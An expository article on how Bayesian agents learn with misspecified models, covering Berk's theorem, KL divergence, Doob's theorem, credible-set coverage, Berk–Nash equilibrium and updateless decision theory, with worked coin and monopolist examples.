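# Learning with a Wrong Model and Acting on a Fixed Prior: Berk's Theorem, Berk–Nash Equilibrium and Updateless Agents

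## Priors, wrong models and plans made in advance

Bayesian decision theory is the study of agents that represent their uncertainty as probabilities, revise them as evidence comes in, and choose whatever they then expect to turn out best. Many standard results assume that the truth is among the hypotheses the agent considers. In the 1960s statisticians began to work out what happens when it is not, and economists later took up the question for agents whose own actions affect the evidence they get. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in the 2009 online post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, departs from the standard theory in a different way, because an updateless agent keeps judging its plans by the probabilities it started with, whatever it has seen since. Both bodies of work bear on how much harm bad starting assumptions can do and whether experience corrects them.

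### Bayes' rule

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to its hypotheses before the evidence arrives. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that the evidence would have had if the hypothesis were true. The posterior is the agent's probability for the hypothesis afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis, E is the evidence, and P(E) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the hypotheses, which makes the posteriors add up to one.

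An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* has an agent who is certain that a coin's chance of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6. Suppose the agent starts with probability one half on each, and the coin lands heads. Likelihood times prior is 0.30 for the 0.6 hypothesis and 0.20 for the 0.4 hypothesis. Dividing by the total of 0.50 gives a posterior of 0.6 for the hypothesis that the coin favours heads. A second head would raise this to about 0.69, and a tail after that would bring it back to 0.6. Each head multiplies the odds on the 0.6 hypothesis by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the posterior depends on the tosses only through the number of heads minus the number of tails.

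The rule does not fix the prior. Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that obeys the laws of probability and whatever else coherence requires, while objective Bayesians also want it to be free of bias, for instance by spreading probability evenly where there is no reason to do otherwise. Philosophers call this dispute the problem of the priors. How much it matters in practice depends on what is wrong with the prior.

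### Three faults in a prior

The model class is the set of hypotheses about how the data arise to which the agent gives any probability. For the agent above, these are 0.4 and 0.6. A model class is correctly specified if it contains the process that generates the data, and misspecified otherwise. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, trace misspecification in economic life to two sources. One is bias, such as overconfidence or treating related pieces of news as independent. The other is deliberate simplification by people who find the true environment too complicated to represent.

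The mildest fault is a prior that includes the truth but gives it too little weight. Suppose the coin's chance of heads is 0.6, and the agent gives that hypothesis 1% and the 0.4 hypothesis 99%. In a typical run, heads will outnumber tails by about 20 in every hundred tosses. The odds will be even after about 57 tosses, and after 200 the agent will favour the truth by more than 100,000 to 1. Bad weighting delays learning, which can do serious harm if the agent has to act early, but evidence eventually corrects it. Subjective Bayesians rely on the same process to answer the charge that their view permits any opinion. They reply that people may start from different priors so long as shared evidence brings their opinions together.

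An agent cannot learn the truth by Bayesian updating if its model class omits it. If a coin is fair but the agent allows only for a 0.4 or 0.6 probability of heads, it will never come to believe in 0.5, however many tosses it watches, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and the prior on 0.5 is zero. Evidence can shift probability between the two hypotheses but cannot add a third. In Esponda and Pouzo's framework, the agent also never suspects that a hypothesis is missing.

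An agent can also put all its weight on one hypothesis. If it is certain that the coin's chance of heads is 0.6, then P(E) equals the likelihood under that hypothesis, the two cancel in Bayes' rule, and the posterior is 1 after any evidence. When the hypothesis is false, this is formally a misspecified model class with a single member. It deserves separate treatment because no evidence can shift the agent even towards a less wrong hypothesis.

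Some philosophers would rule out such priors with a norm called Regularity, which requires a probability above zero for every logically consistent proposition that the agent has an opinion about. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent violates this norm yet seems perfectly reasonable. The agent spreads probability evenly over every possible bias from 0 to 1, which gives the single value 0.5 a probability of exactly zero. The agent's beliefs can still converge on 0.5, because every small interval around it has some probability. With a continuous range of hypotheses, "gives any probability to" therefore has to mean giving some probability to every small interval around a value, not to the value itself.

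### Kullback–Leibler divergence

If every hypothesis in the model class is false, some may still be much closer to the truth than others. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log-likelihood advantage of the true process over a hypothesis, per observation. Write q(y) for the true probability of an observation y and q_θ(y) for its probability under the hypothesis θ. For observations with a finite number of possible values,

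KL(q ‖ q_θ) = Σ q(y) × log [ q(y) / q_θ(y) ]

where the sum runs over all possible observations. Take a fair coin and the hypothesis that its chance of heads is 0.6. With natural logarithms,

KL = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.4) ≈ −0.091 + 0.112 ≈ 0.020

This advantage is small. Over a hundred tosses it adds up to about 2.0, so the record will typically be seven or eight times as probable under the truth as under the hypothesis, which is only suggestive evidence.

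Esponda and Pouzo give an agent facing a fair coin four hypotheses about the probability of heads: 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Their KL divergences from the truth are about 0.144, 0.087, 0.020 and 0.511, so 0.6 is the best-fitting hypothesis, meaning the member of the model class with the smallest divergence. A theorem that the statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966 implies that the agent's beliefs will converge to 0.6.

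The measure is zero only when the hypothesis gets all the probabilities right, and infinite when the hypothesis rules out something that can happen, as the hypothesis that a coin is two-headed rules out tails. It is not symmetric. A fair coin diverges from the 0.9 hypothesis by 0.51, but a coin with a 0.9 chance of heads diverges from the hypothesis of fairness by only 0.37. The formula does not include payoffs, so it measures how well a hypothesis predicts, whatever the predictions are used for.

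### Actions and policies

To act on its beliefs, the agent can wait for the evidence and then pick the best action, or it can decide beforehand what it will do in each case. The textbook section *9.3 Sequential Decisions* illustrates the second approach with an umbrella. With three possible forecasts and two choices for each, there are eight plans, including "always bring the umbrella" and "bring it only if the forecast is rainy". A policy is a complete plan that assigns an action to every history the agent might observe. The evaluation prior is the probability distribution an agent uses to rank its policies.

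A policy can respond to evidence even if the prior used to evaluate it never changes. Suppose the coin from the earlier example, which has a 0.4 or a 0.6 chance of heads, is tossed twice. The agent gives 0.6 a prior probability of 55%, sees the first toss and bets on the second. Under this prior, "always bet heads" wins 51% of the time and "always bet tails" wins 49%. "Bet on the face that just came up" wins 52%, because with either coin two tosses match with probability 0.6² + 0.4². "Bet on the other face" wins 48%. Betting on the face that just came up therefore ranks above both policies that ignore the first toss, and the agent can calculate this ranking before that toss happens.

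The example separates three kinds of agent. An updating agent conditions on what it has seen and then picks the action with the highest expected utility. If the toss lands tails, its probability for the 0.6 coin drops from 55% to about 45%, and it bets tails. An updateless agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility under its original prior, whatever it has since observed. It also bets tails, because that policy is to bet tails after seeing a tail. A frozen-belief agent ignores all evidence and chooses every action by its original beliefs, which favoured heads, so it bets heads.

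| Agent | What it compares, and by which probabilities | Bet after heads | Bet after tails | Chance of winning, by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating | Actions, by the posterior | Heads | Tails | 52% |
| Updateless | Whole policies, by the original prior | Heads | Tails | 52% |
| Frozen-belief | Actions, by the original prior | Heads | Heads | 51% |

If the agents watched a hundred tosses instead of one, the updating and updateless agents would win just under 60% of their bets, and the frozen-belief agent would still win 51%.

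An updateless agent doesn't use its input to revise its probabilities, but the input still determines which choice the agent is making. In Dai's procedure, the algorithm receives an input and searches its models of the world for every point at which they run that same algorithm on that same input. It then returns the output with the best consequences across all of those points. People often mistake updateless agents for frozen-belief agents, and the name encourages the mistake. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong, describes the first version of the theory as one that "simply drops the observations", which can suggest that the agent ignores its input.

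This first version had a flaw, which the wiki entry illustrates with a coin toss. The agent sees the result and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if its choice differs from the one it would have made on the opposite result. An agent that settles its answer to heads and its answer to tails separately may take the $10, if its prior leads it to expect that answer in the other case. Dai's repair was to choose the whole policy at once, and the repaired agent always takes $20. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the repaired procedure as a calculation that uses no input at all. For every mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

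EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where E now stands for a possible course of events, M(f, E) is the probability the agent gives to E if it implements f, and U(E) is the utility of E. It then picks the mapping f* with the highest total. When an input X arrives, it returns f*(X). If it remembers f*, it never needs to calculate an expected utility again.

### Where updating and planning ahead come apart

In the betting game it made no difference whether the agent updated or planned ahead. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, accept that this is usually so, but give blackmail as an example where the two conflict. A researcher who can predict the agent perfectly may release a computer virus that will cost the agent $150 million unless it pays $100 million. The virus would also hurt the researcher, who therefore releases it only when sure that the agent will pay. Judged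 in advance, a policy of paying loses $100 million and a policy of refusing loses nothing, because the researcher never releases the virus. An updating agent that finds the virus already released pays, because it would rather lose $100 million than $150 million. The researcher can predict this too, so the updating agent gets blackmailed.

The two differ because of a cross-branch payoff, meaning a payoff in one course of events that depends on what the agent would do in another. Here the agent keeps its money in the world without the virus only because of what it would have done in the world with it. (The standard example is counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor rewards the agent after one result of a coin toss only if it would have paid after the other.) *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that, to get this benefit, the agent must both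 choose a policy and stop conditioning on its observations while it chooses. An agent that takes the release of the virus as given, and only then compares policies, gives no weight to the world in which refusing would have prevented it, so it pays like any other updating agent.

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that choosing policies is better than updating wherever the two disagree. They argue that an agent that chooses policies can always adopt the policy of acting as if it had updated, whereas an updating agent cannot always act as if it had chosen a policy. The argument is sound within its limits, but it relies on measuring policies by the evaluation prior. The top-ranked policy does at least as well as any other according to that prior, but it may do worse than another if the prior misdescribes the world. *Embedded Agency* (2019) similarly cautions that updateless decision theory works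 in a Bayesian setting where the prior already contains every possibility, and makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation.

A real agent's prior may fall well short of that. An updating agent with a misspecified model class never reaches the truth, but its beliefs move to the hypothesis that fits best. The prior that an updateless agent uses to evaluate policies never changes. Its policy may be to learn from evidence or to disregard it, but the agent chose that policy at the start using the same prior, with any faults it has. What happens to such an agent when the prior was wrong?

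## Berk's theorem: what a Bayesian with a wrong model comes to believe

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied Bayesian updating when every hypothesis in the model class is false. As observations accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the true process, a set Berk called the asymptotic carrier. The agent becomes nearly certain of one hypothesis if the set contains only that one, but its beliefs may never settle if the set contains several. The theorem covers an agent that only observes, though economists later adapted it to agents whose actions affect what they see.

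### What the theorem assumes

The observations have to be independent draws from one unchanging distribution, as coin tosses are, and every hypothesis in the model class has to treat them that way too. The likelihoods also have to be well behaved. Woodard and Rosenthal (2013), in *Convergence rate of Markov chain methods for genomic motif discovery*, use Berk's result to study a method for finding patterns in DNA, and they list what it requires:

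- The likelihood of an observation varies continuously across hypotheses, so neighbouring hypotheses make similar predictions.
- No hypothesis rules out anything that can happen.
- The log-likelihood has a finite average, even if one takes its most extreme value over a closed and bounded region of hypotheses.
- The average log-likelihood varies continuously across hypotheses.
- If the hypotheses extend without limit, as when an unknown mean could be any number, those far enough out fit as badly as one likes.

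For a coin and a short list of hypotheses, the only condition that matters is that no hypothesis may rule out a possible outcome, and violating it usually does little harm. The first tail eliminates the hypothesis that the coin is two-headed, and updating continues with the rest. But if every hypothesis ruled out tails, the first tail would make Bayes' rule divide by zero.

The prior has to give some weight to every neighbourhood of the best-fitting value, but it doesn't have to give any to the value itself. For example, if an agent watches a fair coin and starts with its probability spread evenly over chances of heads from 0.6 to 0.9, its posterior concentrates in smaller and smaller ranges just above 0.6.

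Under these conditions, bad hypotheses lose their weight exponentially fast. Pick any margin δ above zero, and count a hypothesis as poor if its KL divergence exceeds the smallest one by δ or more. Woodard and Rosenthal take the following bound from Berk's proof, where P_n is the posterior after n observations:

limsup [ P_n(poor) / P_n(not poor) ]^(1/n) ≤ e^(−δ)

In the long run, then, each further observation multiplies the odds on the poor hypotheses by e^(−δ) or less, on average.

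### The proof

Compare two hypotheses, θ and θ′, after t observations y_1, …, y_t. Dividing Bayes' rule for one by Bayes' rule for the other removes P(E), which is the same for both:

posterior odds = prior odds × [ q_θ(y_1) × … × q_θ(y_t) ] / [ q_θ′(y_1) × … × q_θ′(y_t) ]

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and dividing by t turns the sums into averages:

(1/t) log(posterior odds) = (1/t) log(prior odds) + average of log[ q_θ(y_i) / q_θ′(y_i) ]

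The prior drops out here because the log of the prior odds is a fixed number, so dividing it by t sends it to zero as t grows.

By the law of large numbers, the average log ratio approaches its expected value under the true distribution q. Each log ratio equals log[q/q_θ′] minus log[q/q_θ], because the true probability cancels. The expected value is therefore a difference of two KL divergences:

D = KL(q ‖ q_θ′) − KL(q ‖ q_θ)

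If θ fits better than θ′, D is positive and the odds on θ grow roughly like e^(Dt), even if neither hypothesis is true. If θ is true, its divergence is zero, and we get the familiar result that a Bayesian with a correct model learns the truth. Accordingly, Fudenberg (2024), in lecture slides, calls the proof for a finite list of hypotheses a simple extension of the proof for correctly specified Bayesians.

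The proof is harder for an infinite model class, because many slightly worse hypotheses might together outweigh the best one. Esponda and Pouzo sketch a proof for hypotheses that fill a closed and bounded region. Their regularity conditions make the averages converge uniformly across the region, so after t observations the likelihood of every hypothesis relative to the truth is close to e^(−t × KL).

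Let C be a closed set of hypotheses whose divergences all exceed the minimum by at least ρ. Let N be the set of hypotheses within ε of the minimum, with ε smaller than ρ. The posterior probability of C is a fraction. Its numerator is at most about e^(−t(min + ρ)), and N alone contributes at least about μ_0(N) × e^(−t(min + ε)) to its denominator, where μ_0(N) is the prior probability of N. Apart from errors in the exponent that become negligible relative to t,

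posterior probability of C ≤ e^(−t(ρ − ε)) / μ_0(N)

Since ε can be as small as one likes, C's weight shrinks at a rate arbitrarily close to ρ. The prior matters only through the constant μ_0(N). A small μ_0(N) slows the loss of weight but cannot stop it unless μ_0(N) is zero.

The prior matters forever in one other case. If two hypotheses make exactly the same predictions, their likelihood ratio is always 1, and the agent keeps its initial odds between them.

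In *Pathwise concentration bounds for Bayesian beliefs*, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2023) separate the part of the proof that concerns updating from the part that concerns randomness in the data. When the number of possible outcomes is finite, the log-likelihood of a record of t outcomes under θ equals −t × KL(f ‖ q_θ) plus a term that is the same for every hypothesis. Here f is the set of frequencies in the record. Updating therefore ranks hypotheses by how well they fit the observed frequencies, whatever produced them. The law of large numbers only ensures that the observed frequencies approach the true ones.

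Fudenberg and colleagues use this to prove a bound that holds for every possible record. The posterior odds on the hypotheses within ε of the best fit to the observed frequencies are at least A × e^(αεt), for any α below 1. The constant A depends on ε, α and the weight the prior gives to the neighbourhood of each hypothesis it allows. The bound does not require a fixed source of data, so it is also useful when an agent's choices influence what it observes.

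### A fair coin and four wrong hypotheses

Esponda and Pouzo's agent watches a fair coin but is certain that the chance of heads is 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. Suppose it starts by giving each value a probability of 25%, and 100 tosses give exactly 50 heads. A head and a tail together have probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 under the 0.6 hypothesis and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 under the 0.3 hypothesis. Fifty such pairs multiply the odds of 0.6 over 0.3 by (0.24/0.21)^50, or about 790.

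| Hypothesis | KL divergence from the truth | Factor by which 0.6 gains on it | Posterior after 50 heads in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.144 | 230,000 | 0.0004% |
| 0.3 | 0.087 | 790 | 0.13% |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | – | 99.87% |
| 0.9 | 0.511 | 2 × 10^21 | practically zero |

The proof predicts the same factor of 790. The two divergences differ by about 0.0668, and e^(0.0668 × 100) comes to roughly that number.

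A hundred tosses of a fair coin rarely split exactly evenly. With 45 heads, a common result, the odds of 0.6 over 0.3 grow by a factor of only 1.5, while with 55 they grow by a factor of more than 400,000. Luck matters less as the record gets longer, because the typical excess of heads or tails grows like the square root of the number of tosses, while the better hypothesis's advantage in log odds grows in proportion to the number of tosses. Getting only 468 heads in 1,000 tosses is about as unlucky for the 0.6 hypothesis as getting 40 in 100, but the odds of 0.6 over 0.3 still grow by a factor of nearly 400 billion.

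A prior that favors the worse-fitting hypothesis only delays convergence, just as it does when the model class is correct. An agent that initially considers 0.3 a million times as probable as 0.6 would need about 207 tosses, split evenly between heads and tails, to consider the two equally probable.

### When two hypotheses fit equally well

Now let the same fair coin face an agent that allows only for 0.25 and 0.75. The two divergences are equal, so D is zero and the proof no longer picks a winner. Each head multiplies the odds of 0.75 over 0.25 by 3 and each tail divides them by 3, which gives

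odds of 0.75 over 0.25 = prior odds × 3^(heads − tails)

The lead of heads over tails is a random walk that moves up or down by one with equal probability. Such a walk reaches every integer, positive or negative, infinitely often, so the agent's beliefs swing forever between near-certainty that the probability of heads is 0.25 and near-certainty that it is 0.75. As Esponda and Pouzo point out, this happens with any prior that gives both hypotheses some weight.

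An agent in this position is nearly always confident, because a lead of only six tosses means odds of 729 to 1. If the agent started with even odds, there is about a 96% chance that after 10,000 tosses it will be more than 99.8% sure of one hypothesis or the other. Which hypothesis it favors depends only on which face happens to be ahead.

A contrived record shows why Fudenberg and colleagues had to state their bound for hypotheses that fit *approximately* best. Suppose heads and tails strictly alternate, starting with heads. After every odd-numbered toss, heads are one ahead, so 0.75 fits the record strictly better than 0.25. But the odds in its favour are only 3 to 1, however long the record is.

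Bayesian estimates can behave even more oddly than the beliefs behind them. Bunke and Milhaud (1998), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes Estimates Under Possibly Incorrect Models*, study an agent that believes its data follow a normal distribution whose variance depends on its mean. In one instance of their set-up, the agent thinks that a mean of θ comes with a variance of 1 + θ², but the data have mean 0 and variance 3. The hypotheses θ = 1 and θ = −1, each with a variance of 2, tie for the best fit. The hypothesis θ = 0 gets the mean right but fits worse because its variance is only 1.

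For this pair, the log-likelihood ratio is the sum of all the observations, which is again a random walk. Bunke and Milhaud prove that the agent's posterior mean returns arbitrarily close to every point between −1 and 1 infinitely often, although only the two end points are best fits. The distance from the most probable value to the nearer end point, however, goes to zero. At any given late time, the posterior is likely to be concentrated near one end point, with about an even chance of each.

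Ties of another kind arise when different parameter values make identical predictions. No data can tell these values apart, so chance cannot favour one over another. In an example from *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026), a worker with a disappointing career has two explanations that both predict the data perfectly. Either her ability is zero, in which case her circumstances could be anything, or her ability is positive and unfavourable circumstances exactly cancel it.

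With a smooth prior over all combinations of ability and circumstances, she comes to believe that her ability is zero. Far more of the prior lies close to this first explanation because it requires only one coincidence, while the second requires two. The prior probability of hypotheses within a small divergence ε of the best fit shrinks like √ε around the first explanation and like ε around the second. After t observations, only hypotheses within a divergence of about 1/t of the best fit keep appreciable posterior probability. The odds on zero ability therefore grow roughly like √t, much more slowly than the exponential growth in Berk's theorem. Jin proves a general version of this result that also covers misspecified model classes.

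Fudenberg notes that the best fit is unique if every outcome has a positive true probability and the model class is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two of its distributions. The class with only 0.25 and 0.75 is not convex. In *Consistency a Posteriori*, Berk (1970) gives conditions under which beliefs converge to a single point even if the model is wrong, and finds that exponential models, which include the usual models of coin tosses, meet them under mild assumptions.

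### Doob's theorem

The endless swings may seem to contradict a theorem of the mathematician Joseph Doob. A Bayesian expects its future probability for a hypothesis to equal its present one, on average. A quantity with this property is called a martingale, and Doob proved that a bounded martingale converges with probability one. A Bayesian can therefore be certain in advance that its beliefs will settle down.

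The theorem uses the agent's own probabilities, which can differ from the true ones. Suppose the agent that allows only for 0.25 and 0.75 currently gives 0.75 a probability of 90%. It then expects heads with probability 0.7. A head would raise its 90% to about 96.4% and a tail would lower it to 75%, and weighting these by 0.7 and 0.3 gives 90% again. But the coin is fair, so the true weights are one half each and the expected value is about 85.7%. The agent's confidence in 0.75 therefore falls on average, and the martingale property fails under the true probabilities.

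Doob's theorem allows exceptions whose total probability under the agent's prior is zero. Here the agent is certain that the proportion of heads will approach either one quarter or three quarters, so it assigns probability zero to the set of sequences in which the proportion approaches one half. A fair coin produces a sequence in this set with probability one.

Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, notes that the theorem is not fully reassuring even when the model class is correct. With a continuous range of hypotheses, the truth usually has prior probability zero, so it might be among the exceptions. Berk's proof avoids both problems because it applies the law of large numbers to the true process and doesn't rely on the agent's forecast of what it will see.

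### Larger model classes and dependent data

Maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the hypothesis that gives the data the highest probability, converges to the same best fit as Bayesian updating. Stanford lecture notes explain that the expected log-likelihood of a hypothesis equals a constant minus its KL divergence from the truth, so maximising the first minimises the second. White's 1982 paper *Maximum likelihood estimation of misspecified models* developed the theory for statisticians. The estimator converges to a well-defined limit, but that limit may be wrong about the quantity someone wants to know.

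Berk showed that the posterior probability of hypotheses far from the best fit goes to zero. Bunke and Milhaud proved that the posterior average distance from the best-fitting set also goes to zero, as does the average of any positive power of that distance. Their result is stronger because a tiny probability on a very distant hypothesis can still have a large effect on an average. If the best fit is unique, the posterior mean and many other Bayesian estimates therefore converge to it.

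Kleijn and van der Vaart's *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006) extended the theorem to model classes whose members can't be described by a finite list of numbers, such as all smooth curves that might relate two variables. In their theorem, the speed of convergence depends on how much prior weight lies close to the best fit and on how complex the class is. Learning is slower in a more complex class because there are more wrong hypotheses to rule out.

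Both requirements matter in such large classes. As Esponda and Pouzo recount, Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1986 that a prior can seem to cover every possibility and still give no weight to hypotheses within a small KL divergence of the truth. Updating then does not converge to the truth, even though the model class contains it.

A false assumption about one feature of the data does not always prevent an agent from learning about another. In one of Kleijn and van der Vaart's applications, an agent tries to learn a curve from noisy measurements and wrongly assumes that the noise is normal. Its model class is misspecified, but under their conditions its beliefs still converge to the right curve.

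All these results assume independent observations. Shalizi replaced independence with the weaker assumption that, for each hypothesis, the log-likelihood relative to the truth, divided by the number of observations, converges to a limit. Many processes with long memories satisfy this assumption. The limit gives the hypothesis's divergence *rate*. Under further conditions, the posterior density at a hypothesis shrinks exponentially, at a speed equal to the gap between its rate and the lowest rate in the class. Shalizi found the results through an analogy with natural selection, in which hypotheses are competing types in a population and likelihood is fitness.

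Shalizi's main example is a process that produces ones and zeros, with the ones always in unbroken blocks of even length. The agent's hypotheses are all the Markov chains in which the next outcome depends on some fixed number of past outcomes and no outcome ever has probability zero. None of them is correct, because a block of ones can outlast any fixed memory, and the remembered outcomes then don't show whether the count so far is odd or even. Chains with longer memories do better, and their divergence rates approach zero as the memory grows. No hypothesis fits best, so the agent's beliefs drift towards ever longer memories. With a suitable prior, its predictions still become as good as those of someone who knows the true process, since Shalizi bounds the long-run prediction error by the lowest divergence rate that the class can approach, which here is zero.

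The further conditions guard against hypotheses that fit too well for a short time. For any record of t observations, the hypothesis that this exact record will repeat forever gives the data so far a probability of 1. It will probably fail soon afterwards, but another hypothesis of the same type, built on the longer record, will then fit perfectly. If the prior gives such hypotheses too much weight, they can dominate the posterior at every moment, even though each predicts badly in the long run. Whether a prior avoids this depends partly on the process that generates the data, so Shalizi concludes that, at least with these methods, conditions on the prior alone cannot guarantee convergence when the model class is wrong.

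### Certainty about a falsehood

An agent that starts out unsure and learns from a wrong model class usually ends up confident and wrong. Suppose the agent with the four coin hypotheses sees the fair coin land heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. Its odds for 0.6 over 0.3 grow by a factor of about 10^29, and it becomes practically certain that the chance of heads is 0.6. Yet those tosses are about 700 million times as probable under a fair coin as under the 0.6 hypothesis.

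This is overwhelming evidence against what the agent believes, but it has no effect on the posterior. Updating compares the hypotheses only with one another, so any failure they all share cancels out. A posterior probability of 99.99% shows that a hypothesis did much better than its rivals, but not whether it fits the data well.

The same problem affects credible sets. A 95% credible set is a set of parameter values with a posterior probability of 95%. If the model is correct and well-behaved and the sample is large, it is also a valid confidence set, so about 95% of sets constructed this way contain the true value. If the model class is misspecified, no credible set can contain the true process. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) proved in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* that 95% credible sets then need not contain even the best-fitting value 95% of the time.

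As the number of observations n grows, the posterior for a single unknown parameter approaches a normal curve centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, with variance 1/(nV). Here V is the curvature of the KL divergence at its minimum, so a sharply curved minimum gives a narrow posterior. The estimate varies from sample to sample with a variance of about J/(nV²), where J is the true variance of the slope of the log-likelihood at the best fit. The two variances are equal when the model is correct, because J then equals V, but they can differ by any factor when the model is wrong. The credible set is then centred correctly but is too narrow or too wide.

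In Kleijn and van der Vaart's example, the agent tries to learn a mean from n measurements and assumes that their standard deviation is 1. The best-fitting value is the true mean, so the agent's estimate converges to it. The agent's 95% credible interval extends 1.96/√n on either side of the estimate, whatever the real spread of the data. If the true standard deviation is 3, the interval contains the true mean only about 49% of the time, and if it is 10, about 16%. If it is 0.5, the interval is wider than necessary and almost always contains the true mean.

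Ignoring dependence has a similar effect. If the standard deviation really is 1 but the agent receives every measurement twice and treats the copies as independent, its interval is too narrow by a factor of √2 and contains the true mean about 83% of the time.

Statisticians can correct the width by estimating J and V separately from the data and combining them in the sandwich formula. White showed that the standard significance tests are also invalid under misspecification, and provided more general ones. Bayes' rule does not make this correction by itself, so an agent that relies on its posterior will keep treating an interval with 49% coverage as if it had 95%.

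## Berk–Nash equilibrium: when actions shape the evidence

A firm that learns about demand from its own sales sees only how customers respond to the prices it has charged. If its model of demand is wrong, the hypothesis that best fits its sales may depend on the price it charges. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) defines a steady state for such agents. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the agent acts optimally given its beliefs, and it believes only the hypotheses that best fit the data its actions produce.

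Economists have studied agents with wrong models since the 1970s. Kenneth Arrow and Jerry Green proposed an early framework in 1973, and Alan Kirman modelled firms with wrong theories of their markets in 1975. According to Esponda and Pouzo's 2026 chapter, this work was not systematically linked to Berk's theorem, which statisticians already knew.

### Why Berk's theorem is not enough

Berk assumed that all observations come from one unchanging distribution. When actions matter, each action has a distribution of its own. Write q(y | a) for the true probability of outcome y after action a, and q_θ(y | a) for its probability under hypothesis θ. The KL divergence of θ at action a is

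K(θ, a) = Σ q(y | a) × log [ q(y | a) / q_θ(y | a) ]

If the agent takes each action a in a share σ(a) of all periods, the average divergence per observation is

K(θ, σ) = Σ σ(a) × K(θ, a)

A correct hypothesis has a divergence of zero at every action, so no other hypothesis fits better, whatever the agent does. A wrong hypothesis may fit well at one action and badly at another, so the ranking of wrong hypotheses depends on the share of the time the agent takes each action. Once we know these shares, Berk's reasoning gives the agent's long-run beliefs. But the agent chooses its actions based on its beliefs, so the shares also depend on the beliefs. To find a steady state, we therefore have to solve for both at once, even when there is only one agent.

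### The definition for one agent

Let μ be a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the hypotheses in the model class. The shares σ are a Berk–Nash equilibrium if there is a belief μ that meets two conditions:

- **Optimality.** Every action with a positive share has the highest expected payoff under μ.
- **Belief restriction.** Every hypothesis that μ supports has the smallest K(θ, σ) in the model class.

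Optimality is the ordinary requirement of Bayesian decision theory, so the agent can divide its time between two actions only if it expects the same payoff from both. The agent trusts its model completely, so it judges an action it never takes by what its favoured hypotheses predict about that action.

As in Berk's theorem, the belief restriction requires μ to put all its weight on the hypotheses that fit best, though even these may fit poorly. If several tie, μ can be any mixture of them. An action with a share of zero has no weight in K(θ, σ), so only the model class limits what the agent believes about it.

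Esponda and Pouzo proved that a Berk–Nash equilibrium exists when the numbers of actions and outcomes are finite and the model class meets some mild conditions. Fudenberg gives a short proof that adds an imaginary second player, who chooses a hypothesis and receives the expected log-likelihood of the outcomes as a payoff. This player's best choices are exactly the hypotheses with the smallest K(θ, σ). A Nash equilibrium of the enlarged game, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's, is therefore a Berk–Nash equilibrium of the original problem. Standard theorems guarantee that the enlarged game has a Nash equilibrium. As with Nash equilibrium, the agent may have to mix several actions in a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

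The conditions on the model class matter, because a hypothesis that rules out something possible can destroy the equilibrium. In a counterexample from Esponda and Pouzo's 2016 paper, an agent chooses A or B and succeeds with probability 1/4 after A and 3/4 after B. It allows for only two hypotheses, and each makes a different action optimal:

| Hypothesis | Chance of success after A | Chance of success after B | Optimal action |
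|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | 0 | 3/4 | A |
| θ₂ | 1/4 | 1/4 | B |

If the agent gives A a positive share, θ₁ has infinite divergence because A sometimes succeeds. The agent must then believe θ₂, under which it should never choose A. If it always chooses B, θ₁ fits perfectly, and under θ₁ it should choose A. Therefore, no shares satisfy both conditions.

### A monopolist with the wrong demand curves

Yaw Nyarko published an early example of this feedback between beliefs and actions in 1991, and Esponda and Pouzo work through it with specific numbers. A monopolist with no costs charges either 2 or 10 in each period. Sales average 34 at the low price and 2 at the high price, with random noise. The low price therefore earns 68 on average and the high price 20, and a monopolist that knew this would always charge 2.

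This monopolist believes instead that sales equal α − β × price plus standard normal noise, for some α from 33 to 40 and some β from 3 to 3.5. The line through both true means has α = 42 and β = 4, so it lies outside the model class.

With normal noise of fixed variance, the KL divergence at each price is half the squared error in predicted mean sales, plus a constant. Let σ now stand for the share of periods in which the monopolist charges 10. The best-fitting line minimises

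(1 − σ) × [34 − (α − 2β)]² + σ × [2 − (α − 10β)]²

Suppose the monopolist always charges 2. Only the first error counts, and the one permitted line that makes it zero has α = 40 and β = 3. This line predicts sales of 10 at the high price, which would bring in 100 instead of 68. The monopolist wants to switch to 10, so always charging 2 is not an equilibrium.

If the monopolist always charges 10, every line with α = 2 + 10β and β between 3.1 and 3.5 fits perfectly. These lines predict revenue between 53.6 and 60 at a price of 2, but only 20 at a price of 10. The monopolist therefore wants to switch to 2 whichever of these lines it believes, so always charging 10 is not an equilibrium either.

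Any equilibrium must therefore include both prices, and the monopolist must expect the same revenue from each:

2 × (α − 2β) = 10 × (α − 10β), which gives α = 12β

When σ is small, the best-fitting line has α = 40, the highest value allowed. Fixing α there and setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β = (3 + 92σ) / (1 + 24σ)

The monopolist is indifferent between the prices when β = 40/12 = 10/3. Substituting this value and clearing the fractions gives 9 + 276σ = 10 + 240σ, so σ = 1/36. This is the only equilibrium, because β rises with σ until it reaches its maximum of 3.5 at σ = 1/16, and from there on the low price looks better.

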